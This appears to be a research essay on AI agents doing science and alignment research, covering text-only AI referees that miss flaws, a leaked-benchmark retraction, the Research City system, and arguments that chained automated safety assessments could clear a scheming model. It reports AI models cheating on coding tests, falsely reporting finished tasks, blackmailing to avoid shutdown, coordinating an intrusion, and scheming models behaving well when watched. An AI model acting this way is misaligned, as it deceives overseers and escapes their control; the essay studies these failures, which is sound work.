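A hundred seconds after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that answers from the benchmark had leaked into the experiment, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

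A human journal might take months to do this, and its referees might never open the code. But the editor looked at the code only because the usual review had stopped. Under the journal's normal procedure, referees would have judged all three papers without seeing the code.

### Referees who read only the text

Another test measured how well the journal's text-only referees could recognise a flaw. They caught it in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which openly disclosed the limitation.

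The referees objected to 69% of the broken drafts but also to 63% of the corrected ones, so an objection was only about 1.1 times as likely when a draft was broken. If an editor thought a paper had a 50% chance of being flawed, an objection would raise that to only about 52%. There is little sign that the referees could tell whether a problem remained, and the journal's editor said they "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". The test used only 16 pairs of drafts, so their true performance could be better or worse.

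Reviewers could do lasting damage in a community of AI agents if they raise the same objection whether or not a paper admits a weakness, because authors would then have a reason to admit less. Agents that learn from these reviews might learn to avoid objections by changing how they describe their work, without improving it.

The referees' criticisms were more useful as suggestions for what to test. A guest editor turned 276 of them into scripts and ran them on the authors' deposited data. Of the 156 criticisms that the referees had called major, 77 (49%) overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 (20%) of the 120 minor ones, which were therefore much more serious than the referees had thought. These results depend on whether each script tested the criticism properly, since a faulty script could overturn a sound conclusion.

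They also show that the earlier audits had established little. Agents could recompute a study's numbers exactly even when another analysis of the same data contradicted the study's conclusions.

### Why access to the code helps

A paper describes what its author believes happened. If an agent does not realise that its verifier looks up the answers, it will describe a normal verifier, and its paper will read much like one about a sound experiment. A referee that sees only the text will have almost no evidence of the flaw, however capable it is. The code's behaviour does not depend on what its author believes, so reading or running it provides evidence that the author has not filtered.

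A year earlier, *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), a study of an automated research system, had already warned that AI reviewers could not detect a mismatch between a paper and its experiments, even if the author had made up every ablation study. An ablation study removes one part of a method to see what that part contributes.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much access to code and logs helps an AI auditor find faults in automated research. They studied two automated research systems and looked for four faults: choosing convenient benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing metrics, and reporting whichever experiments turned out best. When the auditor saw only the finished papers, it judged whether they contained such faults with 51% accuracy, which is about chance. With the code and logs as well, its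 accuracy rose to 74%.

The logs matter because some faults show up in neither the paper nor the final code. Both systems chose which experiments to report based partly on test data, and tended to pick those with high scores there even when results on other data were weak. A reader of the paper would see a good result and ordinary code, and only the log would show the weaker experiments the system left out.

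Experiments with newer reviewers have had more mixed results. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) inserted 357 errors into recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning and tested twelve AI reviewing systems. On the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 79.1% of the numerical errors with detailed instructions but no tools, and 91.1% with similar instructions and the ability to run code. Each figure comes from about 45 errors, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Running code did not help with general problems, such as a method that contradicted the results. On those, the model scored 58.1% without tools and 55.6% with them.

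The choice of model mattered more. With the same one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of all the errors in the astrophysics papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. A capable model can therefore catch many errors from the text alone, but these errors were detectable in the text, such as percentages that added up to more than 100. Zubeldia and colleagues did not test for a verifier that secretly uses the answer key.

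Human scientists have noticed the same advantage. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 experts assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. One expert credited an AI reviewer with finding a bias in the code that nobody could have found by reading the manuscript.

*Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes building this into peer review. The journal or conference would run the authors' code and generate the document that reviewers read. Authors could improve the code or reply to criticism, but could not rewrite the document to hide a limitation. This would work well for the three papers the agent editor caught. It would help less when the code does what the authors say but the experiment is a poor test of their claim.

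The society's public archive discloses more than most human journals do. According to Maier, it contains the manuscripts, code, data, reviews and chat logs. It does not include complete logs of the agents' work or the instructions that people gave them. Without complete logs, outsiders cannot count the analyses that an agent tried and abandoned before it wrote its paper. Luo and colleagues could often detect this kind of selective reporting only with logs. Outsiders would also need the instructions to confirm that the human operators stayed out of the research, as they were supposed to.

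### Correct numbers and wrong conclusions

The agents were worst at deciding what their results meant. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that there was no effect. But a small experiment can easily miss a real effect, as most of the studies of the serotonin transporter gene would have done. For example, the withdrawn paper's corrected accuracy of 64.6% was not significant, which leaves open whether the method worked.

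A community that publishes its failures avoids one kind of bias, but it will wrongly abandon ideas if it treats each failure as a disproof. This mistake would be especially dangerous in alignment research, where a test that finds no deception in a model may have been too small or too easy to detect it.

Agents also mistook faults in their equipment for discoveries. In one case, they plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, the messages a server returns when it receives too many requests, and called the result a "collapse" of self-improvement. Polywater chemists had similarly measured something real and misidentified it. Checking the ledger would not reveal this kind of mistake, because every point on such a graph comes from a real output file. Running the code again would not reveal it either if the server were still refusing requests. A negative control might have helped, such as sending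 the same number of requests from a model that was not trying to improve itself.

The journal flagged overclaiming in about three-quarters of its submissions. The true share may be lower, because its text-only referees also objected to flaws that authors had already addressed.

### Were the studies more rigorous than human work?

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported that the agents had produced more rigorous research than people, but with far fewer new concepts. The claim about rigor is weaker than it sounds.

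One analysis compared 202 agent studies with 202 similar human papers from the same months. Two Gemini models read each text without the authors' names and rated it out of 10. The agents' papers scored about two points higher for experimental rigour and for claims that matched the evidence. But the agents' overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. The advantage is therefore probably due more to that procedure than to any general carefulness of AI agents.

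The judges were also text-only, and the project's own results give reasons to doubt such judges. In one test, all 21 text-only judging set-ups failed a simple negative control that used text with its words scrambled. Scrambled text has no argument to assess, so a judge that fails this control may be responding to a paper's vocabulary. An agent could then earn a high score for rigour with a broken experiment by writing carefully about limitations and controls.

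The difference in novelty was small in these ratings, at 0.39 points, but much larger in a second comparison, which covered research on continual learning (teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones). Of 166 human papers, 90% introduced something new, such as a method, benchmark or phenomenon, compared with 20% of 125 agent studies. The comparison favours the humans, because major conferences had selected their papers and the agents' studies had gone through no similar selection, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Most of the agent studies diagnosed a problem in a test environment that the agents had built themselves and did not propose a solution.

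Agents that mainly diagnose problems could still be useful critics. But in human science, useful outside checks often required a new idea, such as making polywater from heavy water, not just a careful repeat of an old test.

### Shared blind spots and mixed panels

Many of the agents ran on the same families of models, so they shared blind spots. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores also converged on an early leader instead of exploring, which is the danger Zollman's models describe.

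Giving the agents different roles solves only part of the problem. Torres (2026), in *No. 036* of the newsletter *The Hallway Track*, summarises an account by Yue Shen, whose team used separate agents as coordinator, executor and reviewer in a protein design competition. The separate reviewer helped, but it shared assumptions with the other agents, so its approval did not guarantee that the work was correct.

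MoltJournal, which Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam launched in November 2026, tries to make its reviewers more varied by drawing each review panel from different model families where possible. Software enforces this rule and four others, and there is no editor-in-chief. Agents submit, review and revise the papers. To publish, an agent must spend credits, which it earns by writing reviews that an editor judges adequate. Anyone can download the public log of every submission, review and decision.

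The rule on mixed panels is a sensible response to shared blind spots. But different companies train their models on much of the same text, and mixing model families does not help if every reviewer sees only the author's description of the work. Mixing families also means accepting some weak reviewers. The Agents4Science panel contained three families, and its most generous reviewer could get a paper accepted despite doubts from the other two. A journal with a mixed panel might do better to investigate any serious objection than to average the scores.

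Giving agents credits for reviews guarantees a supply of reviews, but an agent that wants to publish needs only to write adequate ones. If the editor can't distinguish a careful review from a plausible one, the agent has no reason to be careful. Others will at least be able to investigate this in the public log as reviews accumulate.

### Research City

In *A Society of Researchers*, Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026) take the design of institutions further. They argue that large groups of agents will organise themselves whether or not anyone plans it, so they would rather design the organisation openly. Their example is the July incident in which about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's security tests coordinated an intrusion into Hugging Face and within days had coordinators and a division of labour.

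The system, Research City, has a few hundred lead agents, called principal investigators, which belong to laboratories. Each keeps its own identity, memory and record. When one wins a grant, it directs about a hundred other agents, so the city has had about ten thousand researchers in all. A human "mayor" controls the supply of computing power and issues calls for proposals, but does not tell any agent what to study.

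A call for proposals works as follows:

1. The mayor describes a topic, a budget and a time limit, and chooses which laboratories to invite.
2. Each principal investigator in those laboratories writes a proposal or explains why the work is not worth doing.
3. Three AI judges score every proposal separately. One asks whether the method would support the claim, another whether the work is worth its cost, and the last whether it is a bet worth taking.
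4. The highest-ranked proposals receive computing power, and any that is left over returns to the common pool.

Some principal investigators are sceptics, whose job is to replicate, stress-test or refute the city's results. They compete for the same grants as everyone else, and the city records their negative results as contributions. They never exchange messages with the agents whose work they check. Asaria and colleagues cite evidence that AI critics give in to peer pressure, and this separation stops authors from talking sceptics out of their objections. It also removes an easy way to collude.

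The grants also give a sceptic computing power for a good test before anyone knows the result, so it loses no funding if the original claim survives. The human researchers who failed to find N-rays had little to gain from saying so. In Research City, however, reputation depends on the success of past projects, and its designers have not settled whether a well-executed negative result counts as success. If it does not, sceptics could still lose reputation when a claim survives their tests.

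### A result that divided the laboratories

The mayor first asked the laboratories to improve pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from text. They converged on a technique called growth, in which researchers train a small model and then enlarge it instead of training a large one from scratch.

Whether growing a small model into a large one saves computing power depends on whether the small model's training is counted. Suppose training a large model from scratch takes 100 units of computing power, training the small model takes 30, and growing it takes 70. Growth then saves 30% if we leave out the small model's training and nothing if we include it. One of the first laboratories measured a small gain but could not say whether it should count the small model's training.

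Another laboratory, which had no stake in the earlier figures, proposed to rebuild the whole experiment and count the computing power used to train the small model toward growth's total. It still reported that growth reached the same quality as training from scratch with about 30% less computing power, an advantage more than twice as large as in the earlier paper. The laboratory ran each method three times, and the difference between the methods was nearly a hundred times the spread among the runs from scratch.

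Those numbers make luck an unlikely explanation, but they are much weaker evidence against a fault in the comparison itself. If the laboratory had chosen poor settings for training from scratch, for example, all three of those runs would have been poor and growth would have looked consistently good. Its runs from scratch did give results quite different from the earlier paper's, because it had reconstructed the training text. BICEP2's signal was also far too strong to be chance, but dust explained much of it.

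Several laboratories that had never communicated with one another then tested the claim and did not all reach the same answer. The mayor has opened a new call to settle it. For now, the 30% is one laboratory's result, not an established finding. The disagreement is still a good sign for the institution, because one laboratory rebuilt the experiment, others tested it separately, and the split is preserved in the city's record. The polywater laboratories, by contrast, copied one procedure and agreed with one another for years.

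Keeping the laboratories from communicating only partly separates them, because they read the same papers and run their experiments on the same computers. In one project, an agent listed the jobs running on the shared system, mistook another laboratory's experiment for its own earlier work and cited its results. If nobody had noticed, one experiment could have appeared in the literature as two that agreed, even though no agent had sent a message or intended to deceive.

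Nobody outside the project has yet reviewed Research City's papers. Asaria and colleagues also have not compared the city with simpler arrangements, such as a single planning agent or a crowd of agents with no institutions, so it is too early to attribute its results to the grants and sceptics. They plan to make that comparison with equal computing power. AI reviewers will first score the papers, and people will then read those above a threshold. Agents4Science used much the same order. People would again not see which papers the AI reviewers had wrongly rejected. Having people also read a random sample of the low-scoring papers would fix this with little extra work.

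## The argument that automated safety assessments will hide their errors

The agents in Anthropic's August study fixed known faults in small models, and those in Research City looked for cheaper ways to train language models. AI companies want later agents to help show that each new, more capable model is safe, which is a harder task. Four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, think this plan could convince a company that a dangerous model is safe even if no agent sabotages the work.

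### A chain of safety assessments

The plan goes back to Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI and now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team. Leike (2022), in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, wrote that people do not have to solve the whole alignment problem themselves and need only build a "minimal viable product", an AI system that can make more progress on alignment than they can and is aligned enough to use. It would not need internet access, long-term memory, goals of its own or the ability to run arbitrary code. Researchers would discard any of its work that they could not check rigorously. Research agents now write and run code for days at a time, so the companies have already given up some of these safeguards.

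In 2023 OpenAI set up a team to pursue the idea. Led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the team gave itself four years to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They planned to build a trustworthy automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one and use it to solve the rest of the problem, according to the AXRP podcast episode *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The plan outlasted the team, which later collapsed. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike wrote that such a researcher was "in sight" and would probably emerge from many small improvements to existing models. He also co-authored Anthropic's April study.

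*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, the paper from the UK institute, describes the plan in steps. Developers first confirm that Agent 0 is not scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. People and many copies of Agent 0 then study Agent 1 and combine all the evidence into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developers deploy Agent 1, which joins the research on Agent 2. They hope each agent will be only slightly more capable than the last, so that the agents already in use can do the research needed to align it.

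People do less of the work as the sequence goes on. At first they choose the measures and weigh the evidence while agents run experiments, much as in the August study. Later, agents invent the measures and write the assessments, and people judge the results as a funding body would.

Small risks add up along such a chain. Suppose each assessment has an independent 5% chance of clearing a scheming agent. Over ten assessments, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Even one mistake could be serious, because a scheming agent might sabotage the research on its successors.

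### Wrong work that looks right

John Wentworth (2025) argued in *The Case Against AI Control Research* that the most likely way for the plan to fail involves no scheming by the AIs doing the research. He was criticizing AI control, a field that tries to stop AI systems from causing disasters even if they are scheming.

Wentworth imagined a company that asks its first really useful AI researchers how to align a superintelligence. The AIs produce "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The company cannot test the answer by building a superintelligence, because a failure might kill everyone. So its staff judge the answer by reading it, decide that it works and go ahead.

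A careful company could make the same mistake. The AI might offer clever arguments for whatever ideas the staff already liked. If the staff asked it to attack its own proposal, it might give a reassuring reply with a subtle gap. They might correctly establish that the AI was not scheming and then trust its research too much, even though an honest researcher can be wrong. Adding more generations of AI does not remove the difficulty, because each one has to be safe itself and also solve the alignment problems of the next.

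Buck Shlegeris, a leading proponent of AI control, replied that preventing sabotage by early systems was clearly worthwhile and that Wentworth had not shown it deserved less than about 20% of safety research. Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found their real disagreement but had not debated it. Wentworth expects scheming in early systems to be unlikely or fairly easy to fix, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

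Neither offered data that could settle the matter. With current models, researchers report plausible but wrong work far more often than sabotage. This favours Wentworth's view, but successful sabotage would go unreported. The two dangers are also connected, because if a later model is scheming, a sloppy assessment by honest agents could let it through.

A commenter on *Anti slop interventions*, a 2025 follow-up to Wentworth's essay, objected that slop comes from AI being weak, so stronger AI should produce less of it. That is probably true of mistakes that developers can detect and train away. But training on human approval also makes a model more convincing when it is wrong. The alignment researcher Seth Herd told Transformer that models are "better at saying things that sound right than things that are right".

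### Judgements that people make badly

Bowkis and colleagues turned this worry into an argument with explicit premises. They are concerned with researchers who fail to align the next model but believe they have succeeded. They set aside sabotage and cases where researchers know they have found no way to align the model.

Alignment researchers rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, probes and experiments on weaker models, because they can't safely give an advanced model the chance to do serious harm and watch what it does. Someone then has to judge how much each result reveals about the advanced model.

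The next premise is that such judgements are hard-to-supervise tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and which humans judge in systematically flawed ways. A task can lack written criteria and still be easy to supervise. For example, few people could define exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but nearly everyone can tell whether it does. It is much harder to tell what an experiment on a small model implies for a large one. Experts disagree about such questions, and many may be wrong in the same direction.

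These flaws can pass from people to models. If the people who rate a model's research tend to accept a certain kind of bad inference, training will reward the model for making it. Human reviewers with the same weakness will then approve the result.

Even routine work involves judgement. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, what situation to create and how to interpret the response. A reader who replied to Leike's 2026 essay made a similar point about code, where an agent constantly decides what to plot and which patterns to mention. These decisions occur throughout the work, so people can't check them separately.

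As evidence for this premise, Bowkis and colleagues cite the ether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light waves. But physicists had good reason to expect one, since the other waves they knew needed a medium, and experiments eventually counted against it. Polywater illustrates the danger better, because scientists misjudged what a successful experiment meant.

### Ten tests and one shared assumption

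An overall assessment can be wrong even if every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and that theory is wrong, they may all be misleading.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Before testing, researchers think there is a 20% chance that a model is scheming. They give it ten tests. A safe model passes each one 90% of the time and a scheming model 30% of the time. This model passes all ten.

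The table shows the remaining risk, first for independent tests and then with a 10% chance that a shared false assumption makes every test pass, whatever the model is like.

| Step | Safe model | Scheming model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before testing | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Independent tests: chance of ten passes | 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349 | 0.3¹⁰ = 0.0000059 |
| Multiplied by the probability before testing | 0.279 | 0.0000012 |
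| Possible shared flaw: chance of ten passes | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.349 = 0.414 | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0000059 = 0.100 |
| Multiplied by the probability before testing | 0.331 | 0.020 |

With independent tests, the probability of scheming is 0.0000012 / (0.279 + 0.0000012), or about 0.0004%. With the possible flaw, it is 0.020 / (0.331 + 0.020), or about 5.7%. The possible flaw makes the risk more than 10,000 times higher, even though there is still a 90% chance that the tests work as intended.

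If the model had already passed ten tests, passing ten more of the same kind would raise the probability of scheming from 5.7% to 10.7%. Even a safe model should fail about one test in ten, so a long run of passes suggests that the tests share a flaw. After 20 passes, the probability of such a flaw would have risen from 10% to 53%. If the model instead followed its first ten passes by passing one outside test that did not depend on the assumption, the probability of scheming would fall from 5.7% to 2.0%.

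These results depend on the assumed 10% chance of a shared flaw, and nobody knows the right number for a real assessment. A 1% chance would leave a risk of about 0.7%, still far above 0.0004%. Real flaws may also affect only some of the tests. But the example shows that an assessor who ignores a small chance of a shared flaw can be far too confident.

Investors made a similar mistake before the 2008 financial crisis. They treated bundles of mortgages as safe partly because they expected few borrowers to default at the same time, but then house prices fell across the United States.

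In automated research, the shared fault could come from the agents having the same training, the human reviewers having the same biases, or everyone using the same methods. Some links between studies are easy to see, as when two papers use the same probe. Others may appear suddenly. For example, many studies might assume that a model cannot manipulate its own training, and they would all become unreliable at once if a new model learned to do so.

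An assessor could rely on a few important studies instead of combining hundreds. But if an agent picks them, the assessment depends on that agent's judgement about which studies matter.

### Why AI errors might be harder to find

Human research has hidden errors too, so Bowkis and colleagues need to show that automation makes the problem worse. Current models do make mistakes and misreport their work. The paper cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks in 29% of samples. But testers caught these failures, so the figures don't measure how many errors escape notice. The paper gives five reasons why automation would make hidden errors a worse problem, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

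Optimisation pressure is one reason automated safety assessments may hide their errors. Training on human feedback favours work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people miss. This mechanism is well understood, and Ryan Greenblatt's remark that training discourages models from admitting problems is consistent with it. Human scientists also write to please reviewers, but they get a few reviews a year, whereas developers can train a model on a vast number of ratings. No study has yet compared how many hidden errors the two kinds of pressure leave in alignment research.

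Agents may also make mistakes that no person would. One might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Models can also recognise an author from subtle clues, so they might recognise a test from wording that a human reviewer would never think to check. Odd mistakes do happen, as with the agents that mistook server errors for a collapse of self-improvement. However, an odd mistake can be easy to spot once someone looks in the right place.

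The evidence that agents resemble one another is stronger. In the August study, agents working on the same failure mostly settled on one approach. But similar methods can have different errors, and human laboratories copy one another too. Researchers have not measured whether errors are more correlated in automated alignment research than in human alignment research.

The volume of research is another concern, because hurried reviewers miss more errors and a larger body of evidence can contain more hidden connections. The problem partly depends on how people use the agents. A laboratory could use the extra labour to repeat important experiments with different models and methods instead of producing more papers.

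The last reason is that a method for aligning superintelligence might rest on concepts or arguments that people cannot follow. Leike addressed this in his 2022 essay. Suppose a model writes a program that works only if a certain number is prime, but can give no evidence that it is. Reviewers should reject the program, he argued, even if the number is in fact prime. Following this rule is safe but means discarding some useful results, which a company racing its competitors may be reluctant to do. Mathematics is a partial exception, because a proof checker can confirm a formal proof that no person could follow.

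People can also allow for hidden errors by giving AI research less weight, in which case automated research might produce slow progress instead of false confidence. But they would have to discount the body of work as a whole, not just each paper. In the example with ten tests, slightly lowering the accuracy of each test would still leave an assessor far too confident, because the overconfidence comes from the fault the tests share.

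### Whether alignment can learn from its mistakes

Bad judgement does less damage in a field where later results expose it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers cannot rely on later results to correct them, because the field lacks safe feedback. If an assessment is too optimistic, a company might release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

They cite a more cautious note by a colleague, Charlie Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026). Griffin describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works but may kill them, while testing it on cells in a dish is safe but may give misleading results. Developers who want a more capable model have options in between, such as having it trade with pretend money and then with real money, where a failure costs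 them only money. The direct test of a method for aligning superintelligence would be to build one and see whether it causes a catastrophe. Griffin thinks alignment *might* have no feedback that is both fairly safe and fairly direct, and treats this as an open question.

The stronger claim is wrong about current alignment research. Leike wrote in a 2026 essay that early models trained heavily with reinforcement learning cheated on coding tests and lied, and that most were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic measured such behaviour with automated audits like those in the August study, then changed the training. Starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, blackmail and similar harmful behaviour fell to essentially zero in these tests.

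Leike's team also looked for a flaw in their own measure by asking whether the models were behaving well only because they recognised the tests. They found a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 more likely to recognise tests and removed it. The model then recognised tests less often and also misbehaved less.

But the audits are still a proxy, and Leike calls them very imperfect. He says researchers are working "on easy mode" while they can still understand what models do. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) agrees that more capable models have scored better on several measures of alignment, but finds the improvement too small given the higher stakes. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s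 chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

Feedback may also be getting less safe to obtain. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August that OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. The company said developing and testing models internally was becoming riskier as they grew more capable.

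The claim about feedback is therefore a prediction about models that could do irreversible harm, and it depends partly on how much more capable each model is than the last. If the increases are small, dangerous behaviour may first appear in a weak form that developers can study and fix. A commenter on Griffin's note observed that progress had so far been rapid but continuous. Another commenter, on *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem*, listed aligned models from the previous generation among the defences against misalignment in the next.

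Scheming is the hardest case for this view. A scheming model has a reason to behave well whenever it thinks someone is watching, so a small increase in ability might turn clumsy deception into successful deception, which audits would then show as an improvement.

### Whether checking is easier than doing

Leike's case for automation relies on the principle that evaluating work is easier than producing it. For example, a football fan can tell who is winning without being able to play, and a shopper can compare phones without being able to build one.

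Leike's evidence from research came from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference that had two committees review the same papers. He estimated that a paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write and that four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Even so, the committees made the same decision 77% of the time.

This figure is less impressive than it sounds. The conference accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each accepted a quarter at random would agree 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75). Reviewers can also agree with each other and both be wrong. Leike recognised that the result concerned acceptance at NeurIPS, which might not reflect whether a paper advanced knowledge.

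He also gave exceptions to the principle. Writing your signature is easier than telling whether someone else has forged it. A malicious AI could hide a flaw in a training program by manipulating its random numbers, and a reviewer who did not know the trick would miss it. Reviewers who suspect that code is too dangerous to run may find it easier to write their own than to prove the original safe.

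Leike first proposed the plan in the essay *A minimal viable product for alignment*. An early reply raised the more general problem that if developers select research because it looks promising to reviewers, they also select research that fools reviewers. Forgery is similarly hard to detect because the forger is trying to pass the check.

Leike had a good answer to the claim that people cannot evaluate alignment research at all. If that were true, human researchers would have the same problem, because anyone who found a solution could not convince the others. But reviewers usually know more about a human colleague than what is in her paper. They can often tell that she is trying to get the right answer, and they have much less evidence that an AI is.

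### Which alignment research people can check

How well people can evaluate alignment research depends on the kind of research. In his April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds. He now works at Anthropic, as Leike does.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | They see whether a score improves | Making a model less sycophantic on a benchmark |
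| Normal science | They run experiments and test predictions | Finding out whether training on insecure code causes other bad behaviour |
| Conceptual research | They think and argue about it | Working out what dangers a future model might pose |

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the first two. Researchers can inspect a model's internal workings and repeat an experiment at computer speed, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. The quick correction of Contrast-Consistent Search partly supports his view, because critics could run better tests with few resources.

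He is more worried about conceptual research. Philosophers and people who forecast the distant future have long disagreed about basic questions, and they usually cannot run an experiment to settle them. A safety assessment is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues agree with him on this point.

Carlsmith and Bowkis and colleagues differ more about how soon the difficulty matters. Carlsmith thinks people may be able to build a trustworthy automated researcher without major conceptual advances, mostly using the kind of experiments they already do. They could then have it run huge numbers of experiments on ways to evaluate harder research. People could keep supervising it, since using a system as good as the best human researchers doesn't require handing over control. Bowkis and colleagues think serious errors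 could enter even the early assessments, when people still make the most important judgements.

Carlsmith also expects help from outside alignment research. Companies that want AI to design drugs or plan business strategy have a strong incentive to learn how to evaluate work that has no clear right answer. But he notes that the solutions may come too late, and that mistakes in other fields are usually less serious. A company can repeat a failed training run, but it may not get a second chance after wrongly declaring a dangerous model safe.

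### Training agents for work that people cannot judge

Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train agents for hard-to-supervise tasks. The first is generalisation, or training on tasks that people can check and relying on the skill to carry over. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests in the hope that it can then design better ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent may learn to predict a flawed measure very well.

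Carlsmith suggests testing how far a skill carries over, for example by training a model on easy physics problems and seeing how it does on harder ones that researchers can still mark. Success would be evidence that the model could also handle problems too hard for them to mark, but not proof, because they could not check its answers to those. Leike warned in 2022 that developers who mainly rely on generalisation are "flying blind", because they may not notice when it stops working.

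The other approach is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue about a claim until they narrow the dispute to a point that a person can decide. Debate works best when the claim follows from a chain of logical steps, because one false step refutes the argument. A safety assessment is instead made up of probabilities that may depend on one another, so a judge who gets every part right can still combine them wrongly. Some parts also remain matters of judgement, such as how relevant an experiment on a small model is.

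Leike reported in his 2026 essay that his team had spent much of 2025 on hard tasks without clear answers but had made little progress. He thought automation could go ahead anyway, because researchers can already measure progress in several areas, and agents with poor judgement could try many ideas and replicate the most interesting results many times. Replication would remove flukes, but not errors that all the agents share.

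Researchers can test these remedies on questions with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having non-experts use AI to evaluate work that experts can already judge, or giving agents problems that people solved after the agents' training data ends. Carlsmith proposes that physicists who do not know string theory try to reproduce its recent results with an AI's help. Agents could also practise combining evidence about events known to be related, which would test the skill that safety assessments need.

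Bowkis and colleagues also propose an experiment in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team looks for them with AI assistance. This would estimate how many errors escape review, which is the main number missing from their argument. It would work best for the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant, which would not include a mistaken assumption that both teams shared.

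## What AI assistance does to each check

Few researchers have measured how AI affects checking in alignment research. More have measured it in exams, medicine, law, finance and software, often with models from the same families that alignment researchers use. This indirect evidence suggests that AI greatly reduces the work needed for some of the checks that corrected errors in human science, but makes other checks less reliable.

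### How often different models make the same mistake

A second opinion is most useful when it comes from someone who makes different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models make different mistakes from one another. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the third expected by chance. In a second dataset, with 349 models and more options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance.

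Models from the same company made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models, using a similarity measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also accounts for each model's confidence in each option.

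Some of this similarity may come from the exams rather than from a weakness of AI. Exam writers choose wrong options that will tempt people, so human candidates would also choose the same wrong answers more often than chance. Some answer keys also contain mistakes. When the key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and the researchers will count it as a shared error, which would make errors look more alike as models improve. Testing human experts on the same questions would show how much of the agreement is specific to AI.

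Newer results are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The vote did worse partly because it counted weak and strong models equally, but it could have made up for that if the weak models had made different mistakes.

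Measuring how similar each pair of models is can still lead researchers to underestimate how often all the models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. Every model failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), while a statistical model based on the similarity of each pair predicted 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number, and a faulty answer key would also make every model appear to fail. But if the result holds, a laboratory that compared its reviewers only in pairs would underestimate how often the whole panel misses an error. The earlier calculation about ten safety tests with a shared flaw showed how much this can matter.

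These studies used questions with known answers, but a reviewer of research has to find errors that nobody has pointed out. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, came closer to that task by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that a Claude model had written. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors. One review by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7%.

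The mixed pair's advantage may not come from variety. It did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest of the other models, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been a better reviewer. Reviews by different models also overlapped almost as much as reviews by the same model. When the same model wrote both reviews, 52% of the errors found in either review appeared in both, compared with 37 to 46% when different models wrote them. Using a second company's model is still sensible, but its review is far from an independent opinion, and the mixed pair missed more than 40% of the errors.

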